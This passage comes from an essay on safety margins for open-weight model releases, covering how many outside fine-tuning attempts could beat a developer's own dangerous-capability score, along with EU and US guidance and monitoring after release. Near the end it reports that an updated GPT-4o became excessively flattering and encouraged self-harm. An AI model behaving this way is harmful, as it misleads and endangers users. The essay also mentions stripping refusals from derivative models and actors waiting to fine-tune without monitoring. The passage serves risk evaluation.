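Suppose the evaluator thinks the spread is between 3 and 5 points, the number of attempts between 100 and 10,000, the developer's lead between 4 and 8 points, and the correlation between 0 and 0.5. With 1,000 attempts, the 95% limit varies by 7.8 points across the range for the spread. At a spread of 4, it varies by 4.5 points across the range for the number of attempts, 4 for the lead and 1.4 for the correlation. The evaluator should therefore spend any further budget on estimating the spread more precisely.

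The claim needs only good evidence that the spread is below 3.6, not an exact figure. If the spread can only be 3 or 5, the claim holds only if the probability of 5 is at most about 5%. Sometimes no further measurement is needed. For example, if the developer had scored 30 with the same lead, the claim would hold for any spread up to 9.3.

Before paying for more training, the evaluator should check that it has measured the developer's own score precisely. An error in that score shifts the estimated outside average by the same amount. Suppose the spread is 3 points and the developer's score has a standard error of 4 points, roughly that of a 150-question test. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts passes then rises from 0.15% to about 15%. With a 2,400-question test, the chance would be about 0.5%.

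#### Four ways to spend $240,000

Suppose the true spread is 5 and its sources have the same relative sizes as in the earlier invented breakdown, where data and method accounted for about half the variance and seeds for about 6%. Suppose also that a run costs $240, a new approach by the developer's own staff costs $24,000, and an outside team costs $60,000.

| Use of the money | What it buys | Spread it would find, on average | 95% limit calculated from that spread |
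|---|---|---|---|
| More seeds | 1,000 runs of one recipe | about 1.2 | 50.6 |
| Wider search of hyperparameters | 1,000 runs with one dataset and method | about 2.3 | 54.9 |
| Different data and methods | 10 approaches | about 4.3 | 62.7 |
| Outside teams | 4 teams | about 5.0 | 65.4 |

With either of the first two options, the evaluator would get a precise estimate of the wrong spread and approve the release. A wider search can still be worthwhile because it may raise the developer's own score, making that score harder for outsiders to beat.

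Outside teams give the right spread on average, but an estimate from only four teams is very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the measured value, far wider than the interval from ten approaches. With this budget, varying the data and methods is therefore the better way to estimate the spread, although it leaves out the differences between teams.

A single outside team's result can't usefully estimate the spread, but it can test whether the developer has a large head start. If the developer is two standard deviations above the outside average, a typical outside team has a 2.3% chance of beating it, compared with 50% if the developer has no head start. An outside win would therefore be strong evidence against a large head start, while a developer win would be much weaker evidence for one, because a developer with no head start would also win half the time.

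A sensible split would be $60,000 for one outside team, $168,000 for seven new approaches and $12,000 for 50 repeats with different seeds. With several times as much money, the evaluator could run the multi-team test instead.

### What official frameworks require

Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, such as fine-tuning, and at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. Matching each actor's ability is not enough to match the best result among many actors, and the elicitation rules don't account for how many there are.

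Elsewhere, the Code includes the number of actors among the sources of risk that developers consider. Signatories must also include a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements in capability and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. An allowance for many attempts would fit within that margin, but no rule requires one or gives a formula. Developers must report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, and they could list their assumptions about the number of attempts and the spread of results there.

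The Code's security rules define the adversary more specifically. They describe one kind of attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A similar definition for fine-tuning would make it much easier to decide which attempts count.

The main American guidance is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a voluntary draft from January 2025. It recommends that evaluators maximise a model's performance, for example by fine-tuning it, and allow for any gap between their resources and those of "a threat actor". It separately recommends considering how many malicious actors may exist, and leaving a larger margin of safety when a risk is more severe or less certain. Like the European code, it doesn't link the size of the margin to the number of actors.

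The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the European elicitation rules. One such practice is reporting whether a model succeeds within five tries. This measure accounts for repeated use of one model, but not for several actors who each train a different one. The 2026 framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI does cover many possible modified models, but it gives no method for estimating the best one's performance.

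### Objections to a calculated margin

#### A guessed spread may give false precision

Reporting the limit as 57.7 may greatly overstate what the developer knows, because the spread is often a guess, and so is the shape of the curve at scores nobody has observed. Statisticians often use Student's t distribution when extreme results are more common than on a bell curve. With five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation of 3, the 95% limit for 1,000 attempts would be 71.8 instead of 57.7. Twenty runs would often be too few to tell the two curves apart.

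However, a developer that treats its own score as an upper bound also makes an unstated assumption about the spread. The evaluator can avoid some of the false precision by reporting the largest spread that supports release, 3.6 in this case, and asking whether the evidence rules out anything larger. It should also repeat the calculation with a second curve.

If those calculations lead to different decisions, the objection holds and the margin alone cannot justify release. The developer then needs a lower score, results from outside teams, or a different safety argument.

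#### Test scores may not track real harm

The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that a model's performance on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on another, even if the two seem related. It adds that serious harm usually requires several tasks in sequence, and a model may help with only some of them, so someone with a very capable model might still lack a laboratory.

The evaluator can include uncertainty about the danger threshold in the margin, though the margin can't correct a badly chosen test. Suppose the score at which real danger begins is estimated at 60, with a standard deviation of 4. With 1,000 attempts and a spread of 3, this uncertainty raises the chance that the best attempt is dangerous from 0.15% to about 15%, the same increase that a four-point error in the developer's score produces. Additional money might then be better spent on testing how much the model helps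 novices with harmless laboratory work than on another fine-tuning run.

#### Comparison with existing models may matter more

Releasing a model may add little risk if people can already download an equally dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer has few ways to intervene after releasing a model's weights. The U.S. guidance also concerns only the risk a model adds.

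The calculation supports this argument in one respect. If the new and old models will attract the same number of attempts, with the same spread and correlation, then

$$E[\text{best}_{\text{new}}]-E[\text{best}_{\text{old}}]=\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}},$$

and the allowance for many attempts cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the new model is more popular or easier to fine-tune.

But a developer who compares each release with the previous model can approve every release in a series that eventually becomes dangerous, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. In the example, suppose each release raises the outside average by two points and attracts 1,000 attempts with a spread of three points.

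| Release | Outside average | Chance that any attempt passes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46 | 0.15% |
| Second | 48 | 3% |
| Third | 50 | 35% |
| Fourth | 52 | 98% |

Each model is only slightly better than the last, yet the chance of a pass goes from negligible to almost certain in three steps.

The European Code partly guards against this. A developer can treat a model as similarly safe only by comparing it with a reference model that predates the Code or has gone through the full risk assessment. A developer could also claim separately that the model adds little to existing danger and that it stays below the absolute threshold. If only the first claim is true, the argument for release depends on earlier models having already created most of the danger, and the developer should say so.

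### Revising the estimate after release

After release, an evaluator can check the assumptions against real derivatives. It first needs to find the derivatives and work out which ones are separate attempts. A derivative's weights can help show whether its uploader started from the developer's release or from somebody else's model. The evaluator then takes a random sample of the relevant models, removes any remaining refusals and scores each model on new questions, using the same software as the developer's test. It should also look for especially strong models, but keep them out of the sample it uses to estimate the spread.

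Suppose that after six months, a sample of 30 attempts averages 47, with a standard deviation of 4 after removing test noise. From these figures, the 95% limit for 1,000 attempts is 62.5, and the chance that at least one of the remaining 970 passes 60 is about 43%. The evaluator can therefore see that the developer's claim has failed before anybody makes a dangerous model. An observer who looked only at the best score in the sample, which would probably be about 55, might conclude that the claim was holding up well.

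The evaluator can revise the number of attempts in the same way. If 400 relevant attempts appear in the first six months, a forecast of 1,000 over two years may be too low, though interest in most models falls with time. The evaluator can learn little about private models from published ones, and the private models may be better. Improvements in public training methods could raise later results, so the evaluator should repeat the sampling instead of relying on the first six months.

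Scoring derivatives at scale would take new infrastructure. Casper and colleagues mention the number of models, their different designs and the constant arrival of new ones as obstacles. The evaluator should give the scores only to the developer, the authorities and others who need them for defence. The European Commission lists public leaderboards among its examples of monitoring, but a public leaderboard for dangerous biology would show malicious actors which model to download.

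A developer can use the results from one release to improve its estimate for the next. If the best derivative of its last model beat the developer's own fine-tuning run by ten points, a two-point margin for the next model would be hard to defend. European signatories already have to consider how accurate their past estimates were, but few developers have published a fine-tuning result that can be compared with later derivatives.

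None of this helps much with the model already released. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. As Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the European Commission can order model recalls from August 2026, but a recall can't delete copies on other people's computers. If the estimate proves wrong, a developer can stop distributing the weights, ask hosting sites to remove dangerous derivatives, warn the people who defend against the harm, and hold back its next model.

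Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can learn more by letting outsiders fine-tune the model through its own interface. It could count the attempts, score the results and stop the service if the scores come too close to the threshold. Casper and colleagues note that a developer taking this step towards open release would typically not restrict the training data, so that it can observe more realistic misuse. The best results through the interface may still be lower than those after release, because malicious actors have good reason to wait until they can fine-tune the model without being monitored.
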